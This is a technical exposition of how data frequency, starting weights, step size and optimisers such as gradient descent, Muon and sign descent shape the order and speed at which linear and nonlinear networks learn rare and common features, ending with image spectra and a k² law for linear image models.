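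The strength of a feature in the hidden layers is an uncertain guide to its role in the computation, at least in nonlinear networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) explore "surprising dissociations between representation and computation" in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*.

### Data that do produce a quadratic law

Because s = λw*, a learning time of 1/p² requires both the variance and the target gain to grow with p. Incomplete labels can make the gain do so. Suppose a network is trained to identify birds in sound recordings labelled by volunteers. One species appears in 20 per cent of recordings, and the volunteers always recognise it. Another appears in 10 per cent, but they miss it half the time because it is less familiar. If a missing label counts as "absent", the ideal linear gain is 1 for the common species and 0.5 for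 the rare one, so the covariances are 0.2 and 0.05.

A two-layer network then takes 3.6 times as long to half learn the rare species when it starts from u₀ = 0.001, and the ratio approaches 4 as the starting weights get smaller. A single layer takes only twice as long, because its learning time depends on λ alone. Depth therefore turns a linear bias into a quadratic one here, provided that the share of labelled occurrences is proportional to p.

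Combinations of features can also produce a quadratic law. Two independent features that each have frequency p occur together in a fraction p² of the examples, which is 1 per cent for p = 0.1 and 4 per cent for p = 0.2. If the network has a separate input that is on only when both features are present, it takes four times as long to learn that input when p = 0.1 as when p = 0.2. The learning speed is quadratic in p but linear in the frequency of the combination, which is what the network is learning. By the same reasoning, three independent features would give a cubic law, and two features that always occur together would give a linear one.

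Without such an input, a deep linear network can only learn the best linear approximation to "both are present", which isn't a linear function of the two features. After centring, each feature has variance p(1 − p) and covariance p²(1 − p) with the combination, so its target gain is p. Variance and target gain again both grow with p, this time without any missing labels. The covariances are 0.009 for p = 0.1 and 0.032 for p = 0.2, so learning takes about 3.6 times as long in the rarer case if the starting weights are small enough. The approximation explains only a share 2p/(1 + p) of the combination's variance, which is 18 per cent for p = 0.1 and 33 per cent for p = 0.2.

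### More examples, each with its own input

The exponent can also be less than one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, study classification when some classes have R times as many training examples as others. Their model replaces the hidden features that a real network would compute with a freely adjustable vector for each training example. They reason that a large network is flexible enough to give its training examples almost any features. The model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one input per training example, equal to 1 for that example and 0 for all others.

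With two large and two small classes, the network has three distinctions to learn. If telling the two small classes apart takes 1 unit of time, telling the two large classes apart takes 1/√R, and separating large classes from small ones takes √(2/(R + 1)). For R = 10, the last two times are 0.32 and 0.43.

The square root appears when each example has its own input. If the N examples of a class instead share one input, that input appears N times as often as one belonging to a single example. Its variance is proportional to N and its target gain is fixed, so s is proportional to N. If every example has its own input, all inputs are equally frequent and λ is the same for every mode. The class's input pattern is then spread over N inputs, with a value of 1/√N on each so that its length is 1. The ideal network responds with 1 to each of these inputs separately, so its response to the whole pattern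 is N/√N = √N. Frequency now affects s only through the target gain, so s is proportional to √N, and a class with p = 0.1 takes 1.4 times as long to learn as one with p = 0.2. The tree follows a square-root law for the same reason, since each of its items also has its own input.

Real examples of a class are neither identical nor unrelated. Suppose each input has length 1, any two inputs from the same class have an inner product of r, and inputs from different classes are perpendicular. Then s is proportional to

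√(rN² + (1 − r)N),

which is √N when r = 0 and N when r = 1. A little similarity is enough to move the law most of the way. For classes of 100 and 10 examples, the ratio of learning times is 3.2 at r = 0, 4.3 at r = 0.01, 7.6 at r = 0.1 and 10 at r = 1. Once N is well above 1/r, the term with N² dominates, so large classes of similar examples should come close to the linear law.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis compare their model with a small convolutional network (a network that applies the same filters across the whole image). They train the network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The network tells the common digits apart by step 40, separates common from rare by step 150, and tells the rare digits apart at step 183. The loss on the rare digits rises at first.

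The stages occur in the order the model predicts. The last stage occurs at about 4.6 times the time of the first, between the 3.2 predicted by a square-root law and the 10 predicted by a linear law, and far below the 100 predicted by a quadratic law. But the middle stage comes much later than predicted, close to the last stage instead of soon after the first. The network also used a different loss and the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight. A single imbalance ratio also can't establish an exponent.

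### How much weight to give rare classes

In practice, the exponent determines how strongly one should correct for rarity. Loss re-weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that is larger for rare classes. In the model with separate inputs, Zhao and Thrampoulidis choose weights inversely proportional to the *square root* of class frequency. The network then learns both within-group distinctions at the same moment and separates large classes from small ones slightly later. For R = 10, the slowest distinction takes 13 per cent longer to learn than the fastest, compared with 216 per cent longer without re-weighting. With re-weighting, the gap never exceeds 41 per cent, even for extreme imbalances.

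Weights inversely proportional to frequency would overcorrect in this model, and the network would learn to tell the small classes apart √R times sooner than the large ones. If all examples of a class shared the same input, these weights would correct the imbalance exactly. Correcting a quadratic bias would require weights proportional to 1/p².

When Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on MNIST with full inverse-frequency weights, it improved on common and rare digits together, with balanced progress by step 70. The digits may share enough structure to follow something closer to the linear law, although Adam makes the comparison uncertain. However, Zhao and Thrampoulidis also cite earlier experiments in which square-root weights were a robust choice. The difficulty of the digits also matters. The re-weighted network classified 0 and 1 correctly from the start when they were the rare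 digits, but took longer when 2 and 3 were rare.

Re-weighting changes how fast the model learns but not its final solution, because the model can fit every label exactly. Re-weighting therefore helps rare classes most if training stops early.

### Clusters in a generative model

Frequency acts through the input variance in Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*. They study flow matching, a method for training models that generate images and other data. The model learns a velocity for each point in space, and points drawn from a simple starting distribution follow these velocities until they are distributed like the data. When the data form clusters of unequal size, a model may generate examples from the large clusters only, a failure known as mode collapse. (These "modes" are clusters of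 data, not the input-output patterns of a linear network.)

In their solvable case, a two-layer linear network must rotate each starting cluster by a quarter turn onto its own target cluster. Every cluster has to turn at the same speed, π/2 per unit of time, so the target gain doesn't depend on cluster size. But a cluster with share p supplies a share p of the points along the paths, so the variance grows with p. Each cluster has two input patterns, with variances

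λ = σ² + pR²(½ ± 1/π),

where R is now the distance of the cluster centres from the origin and σ² is the variance of the points around each centre. If the clusters are compact, σ² is negligible and the learning time goes as 1/p. The cluster with p = 0.1 takes twice as long as the one with p = 0.2. For very small clusters σ² dominates, and the learning time stops growing as p falls.

The two patterns of a compact cluster have variances of 0.82pR² and 0.18pR², so the network takes about 4.5 times as long to learn the weaker one. When it has learned only the stronger pattern, it has moved the centre of the cluster only 79 per cent of the way to its destination. The stronger pattern of a cluster with p = 0.1 has more variance than the weaker pattern of a cluster with p = 0.2, so the network makes progress on the rare cluster before it finishes learning the common one.

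Brandon and colleagues tested the linear theory on three clusters, varying the smallest cluster's share from 0.01 to 0.3. Learning time scaled with 1/λ with an exponent close to 1 for both one-layer and two-layer networks. The two-layer network has no stable collapsed state, and it learns every cluster given enough time. If training is too short, it may not have learned the small clusters by the end.

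They then trained a ReLU network with 64 hidden units to generate three clusters from a single starting cloud. As they varied the smallest cluster's share p from 0.04 to 0.16, the learning time scaled as 1/p^0.72. They counted the cluster as learned once one generated point landed near it, which happens much earlier than learning half of it. A second test used a larger ReLU network and two digit classes from MNIST, with a soft threshold on the rarer digit's loss. Twelve models with shares between 0.1 and 0.5 gave an exponent of 0.749. By these two estimates, halving p from 0.2 to 0.1 makes learning take 1.65 or 1.68 times as long.

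The similarity of examples can't explain why these MNIST exponents lie between the square-root and linear laws, because Brandon and colleagues changed a digit's share by changing the weight of its loss, not by adding or removing examples. Doubling the weight of every example in a class doubles s even when each example has its own input, whereas doubling the number of such examples multiplies s by only 1.4. A linear network with separate modes would therefore give an exponent of 1 in this experiment. The measured exponents are plausibly lower because the digits share strokes, so learning the common digit also teaches the network part of the rare one. The tested shares span only a factor of four or five, so we can't conclude much about very rare classes, but a quadratic law would have been clearly visible.

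### Features that predict the same output

A common feature can also hold back a rare one. If both predict the same output, the force on the rare feature is s − λu minus the average product of the two features times the learned strength of the common one. When the rare feature never appears without the common one, this extra term cancels s once the network has learned the common feature. The network then never learns the rare feature, so its learning time follows no power of p.

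*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a similar effect in nonlinear classifiers. In one experiment, a deep network was trained on photographs of cats and dogs whose brightness had been altered to reveal the class. It classified altered photographs perfectly, including new ones, but failed on unaltered ones. The paper attributes this to the brightness cue being far more frequent than features such as whiskers. But brightness is also a much simpler cue, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

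Language models also generally learn common tokens (words or pieces of words) before rare ones. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), more common tokens take less time to learn on average, across the whole range of frequencies. This supports a preference for frequent tokens, but it is compatible with any of the exponents.

The table compares the rules for p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, leaving out the logarithmic factor in the learning times.

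| What one measures | Dependence on p | Value for p = 0.1 relative to p = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning time, fixed amplitude and target gain | 1/p | 2 |
| Learning time, independent features after centring | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1.8 |
| Learning time, a separate input for every example (Zhao and Thrampoulidis) | 1/√p | 1.4 |
| Learning time, linear flow matching with compact clusters (Brandon and colleagues) | 1/p | 2 |
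| Learning time, ReLU flow matching, measured (Brandon and colleagues) | 1/p^0.72 and 1/p^0.749 | 1.65 and 1.68 |
| Learning time, target gain proportional to p | 1/p² | 4 |
| Learning time, combination of two independent features with its own input | 1/p² | 4 |
| Loss removed, table with frequencies as singular values | p² | 0.25 |
| Similarity added by one gradient step (Bhandarkar and Hanin) | p² | 0.25 |

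## The same network with other starting weights, step sizes and optimisers

The learning times so far apply to training that starts with weights near zero, takes very small steps and moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Changing one of these conditions can change the learning order even when the data stay the same, and in one case reverses it.

### Large starting weights

With weights a and b in the two layers, gradient flow changes the learned strength u = ab at the rate

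du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − λu).

For small balanced weights, a² + b² is about 2u, which produces the slow start and the S-curve. If the weights start so large that training changes them by only a small fraction, a² + b² stays close to its starting value. The equation then has the same form as for a single layer, but with a larger rate constant, so each mode approaches its target exponentially at a rate proportional to λ. The target gain w* no longer affects how long that takes.

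Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the cases in between. Their equation follows from the identity (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b². Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so if δ stands for that constant,

du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²)(s − λu).

This equation becomes the small-start equation when the imbalance δ is 0 and the large-start equation when δ is much larger than 2w*. The version for networks with many hidden units reduces to the same equation for each mode if the modes are aligned and δ is the same in every hidden direction.

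The large-start regime requires weights that are large while the output is already near the right size, for instance a = 10 and b = 0. Starting with a = b = 10 doesn't produce it, because u starts at 100 and both weights have to shrink by a factor of ten to reach a target of 1. Networks with many hidden units enter the regime without any deliberate imbalance, because the units' random contributions to u mostly cancel while the squares of their weights add up. If the contributions cancel exactly, the equation above still holds, with the starting sum of all the squared weights in place of δ.

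In the thermometer problem, the shared temperature has the larger variance (4 versus 1), but the difference between the readings has the larger covariance with the output (3 versus 2). Solving the equation from u = 0 shows when each mode is half learned.

| Imbalance δ | Shared temperature | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.068 |

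The order flips at about δ = 0.05, which is still a fairly small start. At δ = 10, the ratio of learning times is close to the ratio of variances. The order never changes for modes with equal target gains, because their learning times are inversely proportional to λ at every δ. A larger start only makes their curves overlap more.

The consequences for occurrence frequency depend on how frequency enters the data. A feature with a fixed target gain still needs a time proportional to 1/p. In the bird recordings with missing labels, a large start brings the learning time back from 1/p² to 1/p. When every training example has its own input, all the variances are equal, so the square-root law disappears and large and small classes make progress at the same pace. For the same reason, a network with white inputs and a large start doesn't learn to separate animals from plants before canaries from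 salmon. A large start removes whatever part of the bias came from the target gain and leaves the part that came from the variance. (The same limit turns a wide ReLU network into a fixed kernel, which is how theorists calculate its preference for slow waves.)

### What the starting size leaves in the hidden layer

Two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden layers. In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (2023), Varre, Vladarean and colleagues started the second layer at zero and the first with weight √(2γ) in every input direction, so that δ = 2γ. They studied problems with at least as many inputs as training examples, where many linear functions fit the data perfectly. Whatever the value of γ, the network ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

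The hidden layer does depend on γ. At the end of training ab = w* and a² − b² = 2γ, and solving for a gives

a² = γ + √(γ² + w*²).

The weight on directions that the task doesn't use stays at √(2γ). With w* = 1 and γ = 0.0001, the first layer has a weight of 1.00 on the learned direction and 0.014 on the unused ones, so it's nearly a low-rank matrix. With γ = 1 the values are 1.55 and 1.41, so it's hard to tell from the first layer which direction the network learned. In a test with ten inputs, three outputs and 200 hidden units, the first layer had three sizeable singular values after training from small starting weights and ten after training from large ones.

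The low-rank outcome and the learning of one mode at a time occur together. For white inputs, Varre and colleagues show that as γ shrinks, the network learns each mode at time ln(1/γ)/(2s), starting with the one with the largest covariance. This extends the step-like learning to unbalanced layers. A smaller γ also slows training, since their bound on the remaining loss is proportional to 1/(γt). They also trained a small ReLU network on data produced by a ReLU network with two hidden units. After training, its hidden layer had approximately rank two when the initial weights were small and high rank when they were larger.

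Kunin and colleagues add that it matters which layer is larger. When the second layer is much larger than the first, the first layer learns faster, because its slope is multiplied by the second layer's weight. In a linear network with one hidden unit and one output, the unit turns quickly towards the right input pattern and then behaves like ordinary linear regression. If the first layer is much larger in the same network, the second layer quickly finds the best size for whatever pattern the hidden unit started with. The unit then turns towards the right pattern at a speed proportional to 1/|δ|, which can take a long time. With at least as many hidden units as inputs and as outputs, both imbalances lead to the large-start regime.

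A linear network learns features quickly only if its layers start in balance. In a ReLU network with a small first layer and a larger second one, however, small changes to the weights can change which inputs a hidden unit responds to. Kunin and colleagues found that such starts shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic. An imbalance that makes a linear network lazy can therefore make a nonlinear one learn features faster, so this part of the linear theory may not apply to nonlinear networks.

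The scale of the output matters as well as the scale of the weights. Bhandarkar and Hanin, whose calculation of a single gradient step gave a clean square in the hidden similarities, start every weight at an ordinary random size. But they divide the network's output by its width and multiply the learning rate by the same factor. The hidden layers then change at any width, by an amount that they measure with

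k = η²ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/(6D),

where η is the step size before that multiplication, ℓ the layer and D the number of inputs. The change has almost no effect on predictions while k is far below 1. With 5,000 inputs, reaching k = 1 takes a step size of about 71 in the first layer, but only 3.6 in the tenth.

Bhandarkar and Hanin also work out when the change improves a penalised linear fit on new data, assuming the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is larger. If there is no such stronger direction, or the target doesn't depend on it, the changed features never beat the best fit on the original ones. With a fifth as many examples as input dimensions and a variance of 11 along the strong direction, they prove an advantage when the squared strength of the target along that direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the variance of the noise in the outputs. A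 single step favours the directions that a network with small starting weights would learn first, though it can't establish a learning order.

### Large steps

Gradient descent with step size η can settle at a minimum only if the curvature of the loss there is less than 2/η. At a sharper minimum, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the weights oscillate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied this effect in a network that sums the outputs of several parallel stacks of linear layers.

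Under gradient flow, one stack wins each mode. The stack with the slightly larger starting weights grows faster, fits the mode and removes the error that the others would have learned from. The trouble with this outcome is its curvature, which for L layers and a target of size w* is

S = L·w*^(2 − 2/L).

Sharing the mode equally among H stacks of L layers multiplies the curvature by H^(2/L − 1). For two stacks of 20 layers and w* = 1, the curvature is 20 if one stack carries the mode and 10.7 if both share it. A step size above 0.1 therefore makes the winner-takes-all solution unstable, while the shared solution stays stable up to about 0.19.

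Kim and Lee find that training in this range has two phases. While the learned strengths are small, the curvature is also small, and the network follows gradient flow as one stack learns the mode faster than the other. When that stack has nearly learned the mode, the oscillations begin and move strength from it to the other stack until the curvature has dropped to 2/η. A two-stack network with tanh activations behaved the same way.

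This changes where the network stores a mode, but not the early competition between modes. The strength of a mode still matters, because S increases with w*. In the example, a mode with a target of 0.5 has a curvature of 5.4, so its winner would become unstable only at a step size above 0.37. But at that step size the strong mode is unstable even when the two stacks share it. Only the strong mode spreads across the stacks, so large steps affect the modes that the network learns first. Kim and Lee didn't compare the learning times of different modes, so their result doesn't change the exponent.

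### Random batches

In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Suppose each batch is a single example and no two features occur together. A feature's weights then change only when it appears, so the network needs the same number of appearances to learn it, whatever p is. With two layers, u₀ = 0.001, a feature value and target gain of 1 and a step size of 0.1, it needs about 36 appearances to get halfway to the target. Those take 180 steps on average if p = 0.2 and 360 if p = 0.1. The linear law therefore still holds on average, with random variation around it.

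*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) treats finite steps and random batches more generally, but addresses a different question. In a diagonal network, each input passes through its own chain of weights, and the network adds up the results. When there are more inputs than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data. Gradient flow from small initial weights converges to one that relies on few inputs, or more precisely, one that nearly minimises a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

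Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent converge to the same kind of solution, the one that gradient flow would reach from slightly different starting weights. The difference in starting weights shrinks in proportion to the step size. Earlier proofs for more than two layers needed exponentially small steps. The new theorems describe the final solution but don't give learning times.

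Noise can also make the hidden layer low-rank, as small starting weights do, so a low-rank hidden layer doesn't show that the weights started small. Varre and colleagues analysed a process in which only noise moves the weights, without the gradient. The rows of the first layer line up with the second layer whatever the starting size, which makes the hidden layer low-rank. They couldn't solve the process with both gradient and noise. In an experiment, they added random noise to the labels during training, and the unused singular values of the first layer decayed, whereas under plain gradient descent they stayed at their starting values.

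### Updates of equal size in every direction

Changing the optimiser has a much larger effect. Muon, a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, treats the weights of each layer as a matrix. Muon adds the current gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, adjusts the resulting matrix so that all its singular values are approximately 1, and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights. Spectral gradient descent is the idealised form, without the decaying sum and with singular values of exactly 1. If the gradient of a layer has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the step is −ηUVᵀ, which keeps the gradient's singular directions but makes the update the same size in each.

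For aligned modes this makes the equations simpler than those of gradient flow. In a single layer, the gradient for a mode is −(s − λu), and the spectral update keeps only its sign. So

du/dt = 1

until u reaches w*, where the mode stops. With two layers, again only the signs of the gradients remain. Both weights grow at speed 1, so from a start near zero a = b = t and

u = t².

The mode is complete at t = √w*. With n layers, u = tⁿ and the mode is complete at t = w*^(1/n). Neither λ nor s appears in these times.

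Every unfinished mode therefore has the same strength at any given time, and modes with smaller targets finish sooner. With white inputs, where w* = s, gradient flow from a small start takes time proportional to 1/s, while spectral flow takes time proportional to √s. For two layers and covariances of 1 and 0.25, the weak mode takes four times as long as the strong one under gradient flow and half as long under spectral flow. Spectral flow also removes the long initial plateau, because a gradient near zero produces as large a step as any other.

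In the thermometer problem, the two-layer spectral network finishes learning the shared temperature at t = 0.71 and the difference at t = 1.73, the reverse of the order under gradient flow from small starting weights. Each method has its own learning rate, so their times can't be compared directly, but the ratio of the two learning times within each method can.

For rare features with a fixed target gain, frequency has no effect on learning time, so the exponent is zero. For example, features with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 have the same w* and are learned in the same time.

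In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) derived these solutions and applied them to classes of unequal size. In their model each class has its own average input, of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, plus noise of variance σ² in every direction. Then s = p and λ = p + σ², so w* = p/(p + σ²), and noise makes the target gain smaller for rare classes than for common ones. With σ² = 0.125, a rare class with p = 0.15 takes 2.5 times as long to learn under one-layer gradient flow as a common class with p = 0.55, rising to about 3.7 times with two layers and a sufficiently small start. Under spectral flow the common class takes longer, by 49 per cent with one layer but only 22 per cent with two.

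Vasudeva and colleagues also prove, for a single layer, that spectral flow has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient flow, and that the gap grows at least linearly with time until spectral flow has fitted that class. The result requires a rare enough class and several classes. Part of the advantage is speed, because the gradient for a rare class is small and gradient flow moves slowly along it. So they also compared spectral flow with a version of gradient flow that moves at constant overall speed. This version went through the same sequence of solutions as ordinary gradient flow, only faster, and still did worse than spectral flow. All the methods reach the same final solution, so the advantage exists only if training stops early.

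Once the network has learned most of the modes, the gradient consists of a few remaining modes and small leftover errors. Spectral descent scales the errors up to the same size as the modes, even though the errors contain nothing useful. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, saw strong oscillations for this reason in simulations of a linear network, and adding momentum didn't remove them.

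### Muon in nonlinear networks

Vasudeva and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that 99 per cent of the training images of each digit had that digit's typical colour. Colour dominates the variance of these images, and the shape of the digit lies in weaker directions. A small nonlinear network learned the typical images almost perfectly with every optimiser. On images with the wrong colour, the network improved early in training with Muon, but took much longer with two optimisers that use momentum and equalise other measures of the update.

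The same held for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the common classes had 20 times as many examples as the rare ones. All the optimisers had similar accuracy on the common classes, but Muon was more accurate on the rare ones, especially early in training. The linear theory predicts this, although an exponent can't be estimated from a single imbalance ratio.

Muon's advantage over Adam is less clear. On images that pair a digit with a photograph, Adam caught up with Muon later in training. Adam did better than Muon on MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are a misleading cue, and about as well on photographs of faces. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on children's stories, Muon learned rare words faster than both Adam and plain gradient descent. It also learned common words faster, so the experiment shows that Muon learns faster overall more clearly than it shows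 a change in the order of learning.

The experiment closest to the earlier theory was a small one in which a network had to identify organisms from their attributes. When trained with gradient descent, the network learned to separate plants from animals first, as in the linear model of Saxe and colleagues, while with Muon it learned broad and narrow categories more evenly.

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for cases where gradient descent's order of learning is useful. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that revealed the class, and tested the network on images where the pixel and digit indicated different classes. With stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit for a long time and ended up following it more often than the pixel, while with Muon it learned both from early on and ended up following the pixel more often. When the pixel was bright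 enough, however, Muon gave better accuracy on digits without the pixel, because gradient descent learned the pixel first. This effect of brightness fits the linear equations, in which λ grows with the square of a feature's amplitude.

A second task shows that learning modes one after another can help a network generalise. A linear network has seven input sources, each encoding the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven outputs, each with its own decoder, all connected through a shared hidden layer. The correct answer depends only on the number, but training covers 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. With gradient descent, the network learned the shared rule, its hidden layer had approximately rank 4, and it gave correct answers for all 49 pairings. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the 14 training pairings equally well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had much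 higher rank.

The third comparison trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences of numbers counted round a cycle of eight. The training data had steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With stochastic gradient descent, the transformer continued sequences with the unseen step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2, but with Muon it did badly on the −2 sequences. Presenting the training data in a chosen order didn't help Muon, but training the weights in a chosen order did. These tasks are tiny and were built so that a shared rule exists and part of the data is missing. Nobody knows how often those conditions hold when training a large language model, and plain gradient descent is too unstable at that scale for a direct comparison.

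The same paper also describes a task where high-variance directions still finish first under spectral descent. A linear version of the attention layer must estimate a regression from examples in its input. This requires multiplying each direction by 1/λ, where λ is the direction's variance, and the layer does so with a product of three weights. Under spectral flow the product grows as t³, so it reaches 1/λ at t = λ^(−1/3). High-variance directions finish first, as usual, because the task gives them the smallest target gains.

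### Word pairs and Zipf's law

Language has far more extreme imbalances than any of these image sets. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the kth most common word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/k. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how this affects the simplest language model, a single linear layer that predicts the next word from the current one. The input has one entry per word of the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the current word and 0 for the others. The variance λ for each word is then its frequency, and the target weights are the probabilities of the words that can follow it.

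Gradient descent learns the words in order of frequency. If the step size is one divided by the frequency of the most common word, each step multiplies the error for the kth most common word by 1 − 1/k, so the model needs on the order of k steps to learn that word. After t steps, it has learned roughly the t most common words and little about the rest.

Under Zipf's law, the words ranked 10 to 100 make up about as much of the text as those ranked 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training therefore removes the same amount of loss. For a vocabulary of d words, Kunstner and Bach find that reducing the loss (above its minimum) to a share ε of its starting value takes about

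t = ½·d^(1 − ε)

steps. For 32,000 words, halving the loss takes about 90 steps and reducing it to a tenth takes about 5,700. As ε approaches zero, the number of steps becomes nearly proportional to the size of the vocabulary.

They compare gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam in which every weight moves by the same amount η in the direction that lowers the loss, so the frequency of the current word has no effect on speed. But once a weight reaches its target, it keeps jumping back and forth across it with an error of about η/2. Each current word has d such weights, so their squared errors add up to about dη²/4. To keep this sum small, η has to shrink as 1/√d, so the number of steps grows as √d. For 32,000 words, reducing the loss to a tenth takes roughly 200 steps by their formula. Quadrupling the vocabulary would double that number, while gradient descent would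 need 3.5 times as many steps as before.

Kunstner and Bach checked both scalings on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, for vocabularies of up to about 32,000 tokens. The number of steps grew as predicted, with one constant fitted for each method. The theory assumes that the words following any given word also obey Zipf's law, and it replaces the back-and-forth jumps with their average. It does not cover momentum or random batches.

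The advantage of sign descent depends on the data. If word frequencies fell as 1/k² instead of 1/k, a few common words would make up most of the text. Gradient descent would then need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² for any vocabulary size. Sign descent would still need more steps for a larger vocabulary, so with enough words it would need more steps than gradient descent.

Sign descent equalises the speeds of individual weights, whereas spectral descent equalises those of modes. Sign descent removes the effect of word frequency here because each word has its own weights. If the inputs were mixtures of words, common and rare words would share weights, and moving each weight at a fixed speed wouldn't remove the effect.

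### Which part of the bias belongs to the data

The data determine two numbers for each mode, λ and w*, and the training method determines which of them affect the mode's learning time. For two layers, this time is 1/(λw*) under gradient descent from a small start, 1/λ under gradient descent from a large start, and √w* under spectral descent. The table applies these rules to three datasets, leaving out the logarithmic factor, and gives the learning time for p = 0.1 relative to p = 0.2.

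| Training method | Fixed target gain | Target gain proportional to p | Separate input for every example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent, two layers, small start | 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Gradient descent, two layers, large start | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral descent, one layer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Spectral descent, two layers | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The imbalance is in the data, and no optimiser removes it. Rare features take longer to learn because the network is trained by gradient descent. The quadratic law holds only when a particular dataset, small starting weights and gradient descent are combined, so it appears in only one cell of the table.

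The exponents in networks trained with Adam are harder to interpret. Adam resembles sign descent, so it should weaken the effect of frequency, but by an amount that depends on how the features are spread over the weights. A measured exponent below 1 could therefore come from the data, the optimiser or both, and only training on the same data with plain gradient descent would separate their effects.

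## Linear convolutional networks and diffusion models trained on natural images

A photograph is a sum of waves of brightness, and slow waves vary much more from one photograph to the next than fast ones. Their variances fall so regularly that the linear learning equations do give a quadratic law here. A linear network that learns to reproduce photographs needs a time proportional to k² to learn a wave of spatial frequency k. (Wide ReLU networks have a k² law for function frequency, which has a different cause.)

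### Why the modes of images are waves

Suppose the statistics of a set of images are shift-invariant, so that a tree is as likely to stand on the left as on the right. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on the distance d between them. Call it c(d), and let a row of N pixels close into a ring so that there are no edges to worry about. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the wave cos(2πkj/N) gives, at pixel i,

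Σ c(d)·cos(2πk(i + d)/N) = [Σ c(d)·cos(2πkd/N)]·cos(2πki/N),

where the sums run over all distances d. The sine terms cancel because c is the same in both directions. The wave comes back unchanged except for a constant factor, so it is a principal component of the images, and the factor in square brackets is its variance λ.

For example, a ring of four pixels might have variance 1 at each pixel, covariance 0.5 between neighbours and covariance 0.2 between opposite pixels. The constant pattern then has λ = 2.2, the two waves with one cycle have λ = 0.8, and the pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has λ = 0.2. Slow waves have larger variances because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

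Many image collections are not shift-invariant. In a set of portraits, the eyes are always in about the same place, so the principal components look more like blurred faces than waves. The leading components still vary slowly across the image.

### How fast the variance falls

Researchers have measured the spectrum of natural images since the 1980s. An early study, Field's *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (1987), used scenes with trees, rocks and bushes. Studies usually find that the variance of a wave falls roughly as 1/k². *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 for 12,000 patches of photographs, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 for fifteen patches of one photograph of the Okavango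 Delta in Botswana.

The exponent isn't always 2. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a measurement on photographs of trees, rocks and a stream, where the variance fell as 1/k^1.81. Converting the same photographs to pure black and white changed the exponent only to 1.80. Underwater scenes have a steeper spectrum than scenes in air, according to *Spectral Analysis of Guanine and Cytosine Fluctuations of Mouse Genomic DNA*, which uses images as a comparison for DNA.

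*Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes one explanation for the 1/k² spectrum, that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. Neither such a collage nor a 1/k² spectrum has a preferred scale. An image has about four times as many waves with frequencies between 2k and 4k as between k and 2k, but each has about a quarter of the variance. Every doubling of frequency therefore contains the same total variance, and enlarging the picture doesn't change its statistics.

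### From the spectrum to a k² law

In a linear autoencoder, the target gain is 1 for every wave. If all waves also start at the same strength, the time to learn a wave is proportional to 1/λ at any depth, whether the starting weights are small or large. When λ is proportional to 1/k², the learning time is therefore proportional to k².

The quadratic dependence on frequency comes entirely from the images. If their variance fell as 1/k, the same network trained in the same way would follow a linear law, and whitened images would produce no frequency bias. The law also depends on the task. If a two-layer network must output how steeply the brightness rises at each pixel, the target gain grows in proportion to k, because higher-frequency waves are steeper. Then s falls only as 1/k, and the learning time from a small start is proportional to k.

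The table gives learning times relative to the slowest wave, leaving out the logarithmic factor.

| Images and task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance 1/k², reproduce the image | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Variance 1/k^1.81, reproduce the image | 1 | 3.5 | 12 | 43 |
| Variance 1/k, reproduce the image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Whitened, reproduce the image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
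| Variance 1/k², output the slope (two layers, small start) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Under the k² law, making the reproduced image twice as sharp takes four times as much training. Each doubling of frequency contains the same total variance, so each fourfold increase in training removes about the same amount of loss.

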